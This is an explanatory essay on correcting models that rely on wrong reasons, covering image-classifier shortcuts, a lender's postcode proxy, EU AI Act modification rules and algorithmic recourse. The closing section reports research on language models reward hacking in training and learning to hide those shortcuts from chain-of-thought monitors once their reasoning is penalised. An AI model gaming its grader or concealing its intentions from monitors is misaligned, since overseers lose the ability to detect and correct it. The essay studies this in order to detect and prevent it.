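The corrected network based its predictions on the leaf, often on the spots. Its accuracy fell by four points on the original images, where the gel still indicated the answer, so a team that judged the correction by that measure would have rejected it. When the researchers removed that clue in the last test, the corrected network was right 82% of the time, while the old one did no better than guessing.

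The researchers had no images taken under other conditions, so they edited the ones they had. The results show that the network depends less on the gel, but they don't show that it would work in a field. The correction failed on ordinary colour photographs of the same leaves. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and none of the settings they tried made the network ignore the background completely. Much of the useful information about the leaf lay at wavelengths that colour photographs don't record, so the network had little to rely on besides the background. A lender could have the same problem if little in its data besides the postcode predicts who repays.

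The physiologist's job was unusually easy because one rule, "ignore the background", covered every image, and a program could draw the masks. If the objection to postcodes held for only some applicants, officers would have to mark the files one by one.

### Choosing a route

| Route | Cost | Reach | Access needed | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store the case | Seconds per case, plus clearing out old records | Similar cases in future | A system that looks up past cases | Reviewers |
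| Edit a weight, rule or threshold | Minutes, plus approval | Every case the rule covers | A readable model, or a tool like CoExplain | Experts and engineers |
| Correct a concept | Seconds | One case | A model built around concepts | Reviewers |
| Add counterexamples | A larger training set and a new round of training | Potentially every case | The training data and the means to retrain | Reviewers mark the errors, engineers do the rest |
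| Penalise the reason | Marking, choosing λ and a new round of training | Potentially every case | The same, plus the model's gradients | Mainly engineers at the provider |

Research has concentrated on the routes at the bottom of the table. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) lists 22 entries for methods that use feedback on explanations. Ten add a term to the loss, six change the training data, and only three leave the model unchanged and adjust its output afterwards. A lender that rents its model from a provider can't use the first two kinds without the provider's help.

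The lender could still add its own rule on top of the model, such as sending an officer every refusal that changes when the postcode flag is set to 0. The provider would only need to let the lender submit altered inputs. Unlike a corrected model, however, the rule would add to the officers' work every day.

For a lender that owns a readable formula, editing is usually the best option because it takes little work and the lender can calculate the result for every applicant in advance. Retraining makes more sense when the wrong reason is spread over millions of weights, as with the gel under the leaves, or when removing one input means that the others need new weights. The main risk of retraining is that, with the weights free to change, the new model may rely on a proxy such as the recent move.

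The lender can also use several routes one after another. It could store the overridden case on the same day so that the neighbour benefits, set the weight to 0 once someone with authority has approved the change, and give the officers' corrections to the engineers to use when they next retrain the model.

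## How can an organisation tell whether a correction worked?

A correction can improve the explanation without helping the person who was refused. Suppose the lender deletes the postcode flag from its data and retrains the formula. Many people in flagged districts moved there recently, so the new formula subtracts 0.6 from the score of anyone who has lived at their address for less than two years. The refused applicant now scores 1.6 − 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.5 and is still refused. The postcode no longer appears in the explanation, so the officer who objected to it may think the problem is fixed.

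The new explanation is faithful, because the recent move did lower the score, but it doesn't show where the −0.6 came from. If the lender fitted the old formula to all four inputs, the weight of 0 for a recent move means that the move didn't help predict repayment once the postcode was known. In that case, the new weight probably reflects the postcode's influence indirectly.

The lender can see more by replaying past applications through both formulas. These four applicants all earn 40 and owe 20:

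| District | Time at address | Old formula | Retrained without the flag | Flag's weight set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Under two years | −0.7, refused | −0.5, refused | 0.1, approved |
| Flagged | Longer | −0.7, refused | 0.1, approved | 0.1, approved |
| Not flagged | Under two years | 0.1, approved | −0.5, refused | 0.1, approved |
| Not flagged | Longer | 0.1, approved | 0.1, approved | 0.1, approved |

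Retraining helped long-standing residents of flagged districts, but the model now penalises people who have just moved somewhere else. If the two groups are the same size, the overall approval rate stays the same, so it can't be used to detect the change. A replay also can't show whether the newly approved applicants would have repaid, because of the selective labels problem.

### Changing the forbidden input and its proxies

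The most direct test is to change one input, leave the others alone and run the model again. Changing the postcode flag from 1 to 0 doesn't affect the retrained formula's score, so a lender that tests only the flag will conclude that the correction worked. But changing the recent-move input from 1 to 0 raises the applicant's score to 0.1 and reverses the refusal. The lender therefore needs a list of likely proxies, which it can make by checking which inputs predict the flag.

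*Stable but Wrong* (2026) reports such a test on an image classifier that had learned to rely on a meaningless patch. The researchers added the patch to 9,000 pictures that did not show cars and counted how often the prediction changed. It changed for 33.5% of the pictures, compared with 1.2% for a matching model without the fault. Correction with counterexamples reduced the 33.5% to about 10%, still eight times the rate of the model without the fault. As a control, the researchers trained the classifier on extra pictures without the patch. This also reduced the rate, but by 14.6 percentage points less. More than a third of the improvement may therefore have come from the additional training and not from the counterexamples' content.

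Testing proxies one at a time can miss them when several stand in for the same thing. Suppose the application form also asks whether people rent their home, and retraining gives renting and a recent move a weight of −0.3 each. The applicant, who rents, again scores −0.5. Changing either answer alone raises the score to −0.2, which is still a refusal, but changing both raises it to 0.1, an approval.

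*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports this problem in image classifiers with eight interchangeable shortcuts, clues that predict the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. A test that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while a test that measured changes in the model's score found all eight. The lender should therefore record how much the score changes, even when the decision stays the same.

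The test also needs a fair comparison, because any large change to an image can shift a model's score. When Alavi compared edits with trivial ones, such as a slight change of colour, the test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 harmless edits. Comparing each edit with a harmless one of the same kind, such as swapping one background for another of the same type, removed all the false alarms. Edits made by generative AI carry the opposite risk, that a model could pass because the forbidden input stayed the same. Only 14% to 43% of the AI edits that passed an automatic check had changed the type of background.

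Penalties meant to stop a model from relying on shortcuts sometimes also suppress legitimate causes, as Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) show in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*. A lender should therefore also vary income and debt, and check that the score still responds sensibly.

### Results by group

Removing one shortcut can make a model worse for some groups even when the correction is sound. Alavi pasted photographs of birds onto land or water scenes and added a watermark to some of them. In training, both the scene and the watermark usually matched the type of bird. The table shows the accuracy for three groups of test pictures after different corrections:

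| Correction | Only the watermark misleads | Only the background misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background only | 93.5% | not affected in theory | 93.4% |
| Watermark only | not affected in theory | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | not affected in theory | not affected in theory | 98.2% |

Simple arithmetic explains the losses. Suppose the bird adds 1 point towards the right answer, and the background and watermark each add or subtract 2. If only the watermark misleads, the total is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, and the model is right. Once the model ignores the background, the total falls to 1 − 2 = −1 and the model is wrong, because the background no longer cancels out the watermark's influence. If both mislead, ignoring the background raises the total from −3 to −1, so the model is still wrong but closer to the right answer in the case where it was worst.

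A lender that sees one group's results fall should therefore look for a second shortcut before it reverses the correction. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) argues that this problem arises mainly when people fail to identify all the shortcuts. That is reasonable if someone can list them, but the lender in the example didn't know about the recent move until it had retrained the model.

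Comparing groups based on postcode isn't enough if the concern is ethnicity. Article 4a of the AI Act requires the lender to delete its ethnicity data after correcting the bias, so the lender should finish its tests before it declares the bias corrected. It may also need to justify using such data again after the next retraining.

### Data in which the shortcut fails

Developers test a model on data held out from training, but these data often contain the same shortcut as the training data, as the sugar beet images did.

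*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) shows that high accuracy on held-out data can be misleading when those data share a spurious pattern with the training data. In its simplest task, a model had to tell whether a small square was dark or bright, and the brightness of the background indicated the correct answer in 98% of the training images. An uncorrected model was right on 97.5% of held-out images with the same pattern. When the background was no longer informative, it was right on 51.1% of images overall and only 1.8% in the worst group.

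The lender could set aside for testing borrowers from flagged districts who repaid and borrowers from other districts who defaulted. To separate the postcode from its proxy, it also needs enough long-standing residents of flagged districts and recent movers in other districts. Such cases are scarce by definition. Delzer and Bender deliberately kept only two held-out images in each rare group, so a model's accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. These scores proved unreliable for choosing between corrected models. Even with 100 cases, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

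### How well do correction methods work?

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six methods that use feedback on explanations. One of their tests used pictures of clothing with a misleading patch in the corner, like those in Teso and Kersting's experiment. They also measured how strongly explanations highlighted the patch, which they called the wrong-reason score, using three different explanation methods:

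| Correction | Test accuracy | Wrong-reason score, input gradients | Wrong-reason score, GradCAM | Wrong-reason score, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 25.0 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| RRR (penalty on gradients) | 89.4% | 0.0 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| RRR-G (penalty on GradCAM) | 78.6% | 2.1 | 4.6 | 38.1 |
| RBR (penalty on influence functions) | 87.6% | 6.0 | 16.0 | 34.9 |
| CDEP (penalty on contextual decomposition) | 76.7% | 15.9 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
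| HINT (reward for the right reasons) | 58.2% | 29.4 | 27.8 | 51.4 |
| CE (counterexamples) | 87.7% | 8.1 | 24.4 | 31.1 |

A model trained without the patch reached 89.1%. RRR, the penalty that Ross and colleagues introduced, therefore removed essentially all of the damage, while HINT removed none.

RRR looks perfect when judged by gradients, which it was trained to reduce, but much worse when judged by the other two methods. An engineer who relied on GradCAM, which produces heatmaps from a network's later layers, would choose RRR-G, although it is almost 11 percentage points less accurate than RRR. An organisation therefore shouldn't judge a correction only by the explanation method used to make it.

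Friedrich and colleagues also tested the methods on photographs of skin lesions, some of which contain coloured patches. RRR-G lowered the GradCAM score from 35.2 to 0.9, while accuracy stayed at 88.4%. They take the lower score as evidence that the correction was useful, but a model that had switched from the patches to another shortcut could produce the same figures. After correction with RRR, the researchers noticed another possible shortcut in a heatmap, the dark corners of some photographs, which they hadn't previously suspected.

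They also gave each method arbitrary feedback that marked parts of the image at random. On handwritten digits, CDEP raised accuracy by 17.8 percentage points with this feedback and by 18.2 with correct feedback, so it hardly mattered which parts were marked. A lender could easily run the same check by training one version on its officers' objections and another on randomly chosen ones. If both versions improve equally, the officers' objections don't explain the improvement.

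The newer comparison by Delzer and Bender covers five methods and nine versions of image datasets, including tissue scans and ovarian follicles. These are the averages over the nine versions:

| Method | What it does | Average accuracy across groups | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on equally large groups | 68.8% | 35.8% |
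| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with large errors | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the shortcut's signal inside the network | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that signal | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | Adds counterexamples made from counterfactual explanations | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD alters an image just enough to change the model's answer, and a teacher then judges whether the right answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image goes into the training data with its original label. CFKD did best in six of the nine versions, though Bender also helped to develop it. It depends on the teacher judging the altered images correctly.

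Even CFKD made one model worse, reducing accuracy in the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2% on one version of the tissue scans. An organisation therefore can't safely pick the method with the best average and skip its own tests. The other four methods are harder to use because someone must first label which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels by grouping similar explanations, but the labels were too poor to use in four of the nine versions.

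### Running the old and new versions side by side

The lender can score each new application with both formulas but use only the old one to make decisions. This reveals disagreements within days and exposes nobody to an untested formula, but it doesn't show whether the applicants only the new formula would approve would repay their loans. To learn that, the lender could randomly assign some applicants to the new formula. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes such A/B tests as a common way to try out updates. It also notes that the Act's research exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and that separate rules apply to such tests of high-risk systems.

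A side-by-side run should include everything that uses the model's output. In CERRE's example, a hospital updates a model that estimates the risk of surgery, and the new version is more accurate for elderly patients. Another system uses those estimates to set the sensitivity of its alarms after the operation. Its alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed that system. A lender that also uses its credit score to set interest rates could have the same problem.

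The organisation has to repeat the tests after every retraining. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) argues for removing shortcuts from the data instead of the model, so that they can't return when someone trains the next version. For the lender, that would mean removing the proxies as well as the postcode column.

### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, manufacturers generally have to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before significantly changing an authorised medical device. A predetermined change control plan lets them change AI software without reapplying if the FDA authorised those changes along with the original device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined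 change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact.

For the pneumonia model that relied on signs of old age, a plan could allow the manufacturer to retrain it on new scans, provided that accuracy didn't fall in any age group and that hiding the bones didn't change the output. Setting these conditions in advance prevents the manufacturer from choosing whichever test makes the new version look best. But people often discover shortcuts unexpectedly, and a repair that the plan doesn't cover may need a new application, even if it is urgent.

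The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. Providers of credit models carry out this assessment themselves. They must repeat it after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning in use are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

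It is unclear whether many ordinary repairs affect compliance. CERRE describes one retailer that retrains its hiring tool each year on recent applications, which slightly shifts the tool's accuracy between demographic groups, and another that adjusts the scoring weights through the vendor's settings. Either change could affect compliance, depending on what the original assessment covered. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes do.

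Under Article 25, a deployer or anyone else who makes a substantial modification to a system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. A lender that sets the postcode weight to 0 in a rented model might therefore become responsible for the whole model. The lender would be safer asking the original provider to make the change, or having the provider include such adjustments in its assessment from the start.

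### Does the AI Act discourage repairs?

Credit models in use before 2 December 2027 pose a further difficulty, because under Article 111(2) they lose their exemption from the high-risk rules once their design changes significantly. The Digital Omnibus explains that the exemption applies to each type and model, so a provider can keep selling new copies of an unchanged system.

A lender that discovers a fault in 2028 could therefore have to pay for both a thorough repair and compliance with the Act. It could avoid the compliance cost by leaving the fault alone or making a smaller change that fixes less of it. Recital 177 of the Act treats a significant change in design as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, but the exception for planned changes may not help, because an old model has never had a conformity assessment in which anyone could have planned the repair.

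Critics have focused on a different incentive. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, calls the provision "a loophole" that encourages companies to launch risky systems before the deadline. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warns that a hiring system launched in time could stay outside the Act indefinitely. Legal 500 warns that launching early exempts a system only until its first significant redesign.

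There is a good case for giving existing systems some protection, because companies put them into use lawfully and the standards they would have to meet are late. A redesign is also a sensible time to require documentation and tests, because engineers are already working on the model and, as the retrained loan formula shows, a well-meant correction can harm people who were not harmed before. Small repairs may not count as significant changes. Until December 2027, the rule encourages repairs, because a lender that fixes its model before then keeps the exemption.

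These arguments justify a delay better than a permanent exemption. Nobody can yet measure how many repairs the rule will prevent, but it makes keeping a faulty model cheaper than redesigning it. A fixed deadline, like the one in August 2030 for public authorities, would still give private lenders time to prepare, but would stop them from avoiding the Act by leaving a fault in place.

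## What happens when the people being judged act on their explanations?

While a lender tests a new version of its model, refused applicants may already be acting on explanations of the old one. They reapply with new figures, which later become training data, so an explanation can change the model even if nobody objects to it. Suppose the lender still uses its original formula, with the postcode flag, and has told the refused applicant that 17.5 more income or 14 less debt would have been enough.

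### The cheapest change that works

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, treat recourse as an optimisation problem:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here x stands for the applicant's inputs, a for the changes to them, and f for the model's decision, with +1 meaning approval. A(x) contains only the changes that the applicant could make. It excludes changes to immutable inputs such as age, and it allows some inputs to change in only one direction, since people can gain a doctorate but can't lose one. It can also exclude changes that a lender shouldn't ask for, such as a divorce.

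The applicant scores −0.7, so they need a rise in income i and a cut in debt d such that 0.04i + 0.05d is at least 0.7. Debt can fall by at most 20, and the postcode stays the same. Combining the two changes also works, for example by raising income by 7.5 and cutting debt by 8.

Ustun and colleagues propose one measure of how hard a change is: count how many percentiles a person has to move among the lender's customers on each input, and take the largest move. Suppose the full rise in income would take the applicant past 30% of customers, and the full cut in debt past 20%. Those changes then score 0.30 and 0.20. If customers are spread evenly over those ranges, the mixture of the two scores only about 0.13.

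Sometimes an applicant can't make any change that would reverse the decision. For example, someone in a flagged district who earns 30 and owes nothing scores −0.1. If they can't earn more, they have no recourse under the model, however well the lender explains it.

Routine choices by engineers can put people in this position. Ustun and colleagues trained several models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers, varying a setting that makes a model use fewer inputs. The setting hardly affected accuracy, but at its higher values some people lost all recourse, and the median cost of recourse for the rest rose from 0.20 to 0.39. Some people had no recourse because one input recorded whether a customer had ever defaulted. Recording only recent defaults instead would give them recourse. In another test, the researchers left everyone under 35 out of the training data. The median cost of recourse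 for young adults was 0.66 with this model and 0.14 with one trained on all ages, although both approved the same share of applicants.

### Why changing one thing moves others

The formula assumes that people can change one input without changing the others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show why this gives bad advice. In their example, a bank approves a loan if salary plus five times savings comes to at least $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 saved, which gives $200,000. The ordinary counterfactual is a salary of $100,000, a raise of $25,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to savings, which is enough to reach $225,000 (85,000 + 5 × 28,000). The raise in the ordinary counterfactual is therefore two and a half times as large as necessary.

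Advice can also fail if it ignores such links. If the refused applicant needs a car for a better-paid job and borrows 10 to buy it, an income of 57.5 gives a score of −0.5 instead of 0, and they would need to earn 70 to reach 0.

Karimi and colleagues search for the action that takes the least effort, instead of the counterfactual, which is the nearest set of inputs that would be approved. They use a causal model, a set of equations stating how each input depends on the others. An action fixes one or more inputs, the equations determine how the inputs that depend on them change, and the lender's model scores the result. They prove that acting only on the inputs named in a counterfactual is in general guaranteed to work only if those inputs don't affect any others.

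The causal equations are hard to obtain. The survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes later work by Karimi's group that uses partial causal knowledge, for example by estimating the average effect of an action. A lender can then say how taking a second job affects people on average, but this may be wrong for a particular applicant. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) adds that people have their own hard and soft limits. Someone who looks after a parent may be unable to take a second job, while someone else would just prefer not to.

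Circumstances also change between the two applications. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) object that existing methods assume a returning applicant's hidden conditions have stayed the same. Their methods allow some of those conditions to change, and work best with records of the same people before and after they acted. A lender could collect such records by linking repeat applications.

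### When the model changes first

The applicant spends a year cutting their debt from 20 to 6, which would have brought their score to 0 under the old formula. Meanwhile, the lender retrains the model on more recent loans, and the constant in the formula falls from −0.5 to −0.8. The applicant now scores 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.3, and the lender refuses them again.

Any fall in the constant would have had the same result, because advice that requires the smallest change from people takes them exactly to the threshold. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, prove more generally that if updates shift a model at random, advice that requires smaller changes from people is more likely to fail.

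They also measured how often the advice fails. They trained a model on one dataset, generated advice for the people it rejected, trained a second model on changed data, and checked whether the second model would accept those who had followed the advice. For bail records from 1978 and 1980, 98% of the counterfactual advice from a logistic regression model failed, although both the first and second models were about 95% accurate. With gradient-boosted trees, less than 1% failed. Advice based on a causal model could also fail. On German credit data, 96% of it failed with one type of predictive model and none with another.

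A lender can protect applicants by asking for more at the start. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced a method called ROAR, which chooses the new inputs x″ by solving

minimise over x″: max over δ of [loss(f with weights w + δ, x″)] + λ × cost(x, x″)

The inner step finds the small change δ in the model's weights w that would most spoil the advice. The outer step finds inputs that would win approval even after that change, and λ sets how much the applicant's effort counts. If the lender had allowed for a fall of 0.3 in the constant, it would have told the refused applicant to pay off the whole 20. That is 6 more than the ordinary advice, and it gives exactly 0 under the new formula.

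These are the results for logistic regression, where cost is the total change across all inputs:

| Data | Ordinary advice: cost | Still works after the update | ROAR: cost | Still works after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, corrected records | 1.02 | 54% | 3.13 | 94% |
| Small business loans, different years | 3.57 | 31% | 3.14 | 98% |
| Pupils, different school | 8.37 | 29% | 10.88 | 67% |

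On the German data, ROAR tripled the effort needed to follow its advice, although Upadhyay and colleagues write that it doesn't substantially increase that effort. With a neural network on the same data, 22% of ROAR's advice didn't work even on the original model.

The failure rates differ widely between the two studies. Rawal and colleagues found that 4% of the advice failed, while Upadhyay and colleagues found 46%, although both teams tested the same counterfactual method on logistic regression and the corrected German credit data. A lender therefore can't rely on either study for its own failure rate, but it could measure that rate by checking how often this year's model would reject someone who had followed last year's advice.

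### When many people follow the advice

In those experiments the data changed for outside reasons, but advice can also change the data if enough people follow it. *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse* (Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues, 2023) simulated this over 50 rounds. In each round, 5% of the rejected people received advice and followed it, and the model was then retrained on everyone's new figures. The advice moved people just past the threshold, and the simulation then counted them as good borrowers. The model therefore learned to classify people near the threshold as safe, and the threshold tended to move towards the people the model had been rejecting.

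The models got worse at classifying people who were not in their training data. On one set of credit card data, the F-score, a measure of accuracy, fell by more than 10 percentage points on average. On an artificial dataset, the first and last models classified up to nearly a quarter of the people differently. Such shifts can change the decision for someone who never received any advice.

The size of the damage depends on an assumption, which Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge, that the lender comes to consider everyone who follows the advice creditworthy. A lender that waited to see who repaid would notice the problem sooner than one that retrained on its own approvals.

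If the number of places is fixed, advice fails for a different reason. Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated 100 people competing for 10 places per round, with 8 to 12 newcomers each time. They define the reliability of recourse as

reliability = people who reached the old threshold and got a place / people who reached the old threshold

If 25 people do what the lender asked and only 5 of them get a loan, reliability is 20%. In the simplest version of the simulation, people either followed the advice exactly or did nothing. Reliability came close to zero when about half or more of them acted in each round and at least nine newcomers arrived. Because so many people were tied at exactly the score they had been aiming for, the threshold hardly moved, and a lender that watched only its threshold would have missed the failure.

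More recently, Jabbari (2026) tried to plan for the competition in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*. He found that advice aimed at the old threshold took effort to follow and barely improved people's chances over doing nothing. His method predicts how far the threshold will rise and sets each person a higher target, with a limit on how much they can change. In one test on Californian income data, raising that limit sixfold increased the success rate of rejected people from 9.6% to 51.4%, but the average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11. A single target for everyone achieved about the same success with an average effort of 0.61.

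They could also be unequal. On another income dataset, the method gave advice to 84% of the eligible men and 67% of the eligible women, and raised the men's success rate by 23 percentage points and the women's by 11.

Giving rejected people better targets doesn't create more places, so each extra success among them pushes out somebody who would otherwise have got in. Jabbari's success rate doesn't count the people displaced. This matters a great deal for university admissions, but less for a lender that approves everyone it expects to be profitable, unless it runs short of money to lend.

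### Real improvement and gaming

An applicant can reduce their debt to 6 by paying off 14, or by moving 14 into a relative's name. Both routes give a score of 0, but only the first is likely to make repayment easier. The second is gaming, which changes the model's output without changing the outcome the model is meant to predict.

Gaming hurts honest applicants too. If many people hide debts, a low reported debt predicts repayment less well, and a retrained model will give it less weight. Suppose the weight shrinks from −0.05 to −0.03. Someone who really reduced their debt by 14 then gains 0.42 points instead of 0.7. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle as moving goalposts, in which the lender keeps redesigning its model and each round of advice soon stops working.

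People can game a model unintentionally by following the lender's advice. In the study by Ustun and colleagues, one credit model's list of helpful changes for a typical 28-year-old included going from zero to one payment 60 to 89 days late. The model had presumably picked up an accidental pattern in the data. No sensible lender would send that advice, but a lender could pass on less absurd suggestions, such as getting a telephone.

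The causal models that Karimi and colleagues use don't remove this problem, because they predict how an action affects the applicant's other inputs, while the lender needs to know how it affects repayment. Avasarala and colleagues model both effects, then look for a stable model, one that doesn't change when the lender retrains it on data from people who have responded to it. Repeated retraining reaches such a model if people's responses are weak enough compared with how strongly the training constrains the weights. On credit data, accounting for the causal effects reduced the incentive to game the model.

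The approach requires knowing those effects, and it assumes a linear model and a particular form of cost function. Under these assumptions the best action doesn't depend on the person's own figures, so everyone gets the same advice. This simplifies the mathematics, but recourse was supposed to give people advice specific to their own case.

Ustun and colleagues suggest a simpler approach of listing all the changes that would win approval and keeping only those that are also likely to improve repayment. A lender can find out which changes improve repayment only if it approves some of the people who followed its advice.

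### Should lenders honour their advice?

Rawal and colleagues consider it critical that a lender approve anyone who reapplies after doing everything it recommended. Otherwise people rearrange their lives for nothing, and the lender loses credibility. Fonseca and colleagues even call it irresponsible to promise a reward that may not come.

The main objection is that the new model may be right. If the applicant is likely to default, approval could harm them as well as the lender. For this reason, Ustun and colleagues doubt that lenders should always disclose how to reverse a refusal. Altmeyer and colleagues add that lenders will probably stop giving advice if they lose money on it. These researchers propose making the advice more demanding from the start, so that applicants bear part of the cost that their success imposes on others.

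Honouring its advice to a single returning applicant may cost the lender little. Suppose the lender earns 300 on each loan that is repaid and loses 900 on each default. If the new model puts the repayment rate for people like this applicant at 70%, the lender loses an average of 60 per loan (0.3 × 900 − 0.7 × 300). The applicant, relying on the lender's advice, has found 14,000 to pay off debt. They still benefit from owing less, but they might have used the money differently. The lender also chose when to retrain, and it could have kept the old formula for people who were already acting on it.

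The case is weaker when the applicant hid the debt, or when the lender has 10 places and has made the same promise to 25 people. A lender could deal with both problems by promising approval to an applicant who shows within twelve months that they have repaid 14 from their own money and whose other figures haven't got worse, and by limiting how many such offers it makes. If the lender can't promise anything, Fonseca and colleagues recommend that it tell people how reliable its past advice has been.

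A legal duty to honour all advice would be riskier. Neither the GDPR nor US credit law requires lenders to give advice, so a lender could avoid the duty by giving only the reasons for its decisions.

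## What do developers of language models do with explanations of their models?

If developers score a language model's written reasoning during training, the reasoning can come to look better without the model behaving any better. Similarly, a loan applicant who moves a debt into a relative's name improves their credit score without becoming a safer borrower.

Developers of language models use both the model's written reasoning and findings about its internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes while processing a text, as their two main kinds of explanation. Either can reveal a fault that is invisible in the final answer.

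### Reading the reasoning or scoring it

Much of a modern language model's training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader (usually a program) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to get a high score without doing the task as intended.

Suppose a lender trains a language model to assess loan files and grades it on whether its decisions match the ones on record. Some files still contain the recorded decision in an officer's note, so the model can copy it and ignore the applicant's finances. Its assessments then look excellent, but its reasoning may include a line such as "the note already gives the decision, so I'll use that".

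In 2025, OpenAI's researchers tested how much a model's written reasoning reveals. In *CoT Monitoring* (CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for this reasoning), the language model GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model that was working on programming tasks. GPT-4o could detect shortcuts far better this way than by checking only the stronger model's actions and outputs.

It is tempting to go further and deduct points whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. In the loan example, suppose copying the note scores 1, a real assessment scores 0.6 on average, and the penalty is 0.5:

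| Behaviour | Score without a penalty | Score with a penalty on the reasoning | Score if the note is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real assessment | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Copying, and the reasoning mentions it | 1 | 0.5 | not possible |
| Copying, and the reasoning doesn't mention it | 1 | 1 | not possible |

The penalty makes a real assessment score higher than open copying, but copying without mentioning it still scores highest. Training can therefore teach the model to stop mentioning the copying but continue doing it. Removing the note makes a real assessment score highest, whatever the reasoning contains.

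The penalty that Ross and colleagues added to the loss is less exposed to this problem because it applies to a measurement of how strongly an input affects the model's probabilities. Written reasoning is part of the model's output, so it can change while the input's influence stays the same.

OpenAI's results were mixed, as the table would suggest. Including the monitor in the reward produced more capable and better-behaved models when the training pressure was light. Under heavier pressure, the models still took shortcuts, but their reasoning no longer revealed their intention to do so.

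### The accidental penalty at Google

Google made this mistake by accident, as Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report. In a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

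| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% of all shortcuts |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have concluded that the penalty was working, but the second row shows that the problem was getting worse.

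The three rows can be combined in a rough calculation. Out of 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 would be unmentioned in the reasoning and 888 mentioned. If the number of shortcuts rose as much as the signs of them did, there would be 1,260 at the end, 459 unmentioned and 801 mentioned. The unmentioned ones would have quadrupled, while the mentioned ones would have fallen by only about a tenth. Much of the 61% drop would then come from reasoning where the shortcut was still mentioned in some way, but in different words.

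Google also examined a comparable run after removing the reasoning from view. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. This was one small run, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger models, but the direction agrees with OpenAI's result. Reading the reasoning remained useful, since it would have revealed nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts at the end of the run, down from almost nine-tenths.

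### Changing the task, the grader or the data

According to Zvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google describes monitoring of written reasoning as one of its most effective techniques. Engineers use the reasoning to find and fix whatever rewarded a shortcut, which makes the training tasks harder to cheat on. Google avoids using the monitors' output as a training signal.

The lender can make several such repairs. It can change the task by deleting officers' notes from the files. It can change the grader, for example by comparing the model's decision with one made by a second officer who hasn't seen the first one's note. Or it can change the data by adding files in which the note is wrong, so that copying it gives the wrong answer. These files work like Teso and Kersting's counterexamples. None of these changes rewards the model for leaving something out of its reasoning.

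Fixing the cause of each fault takes longer than adding a penalty, because someone has to find the cause first. Nobody can tell from the reasoning alone when a light penalty has become a heavy one, because the penalty changes the reasoning. A developer who is short of time and cites OpenAI's result to argue for a light penalty would therefore need another way to count shortcuts, such as inspecting the solutions. Anyone who has that can put it in the grader and leave the reasoning out of the score.

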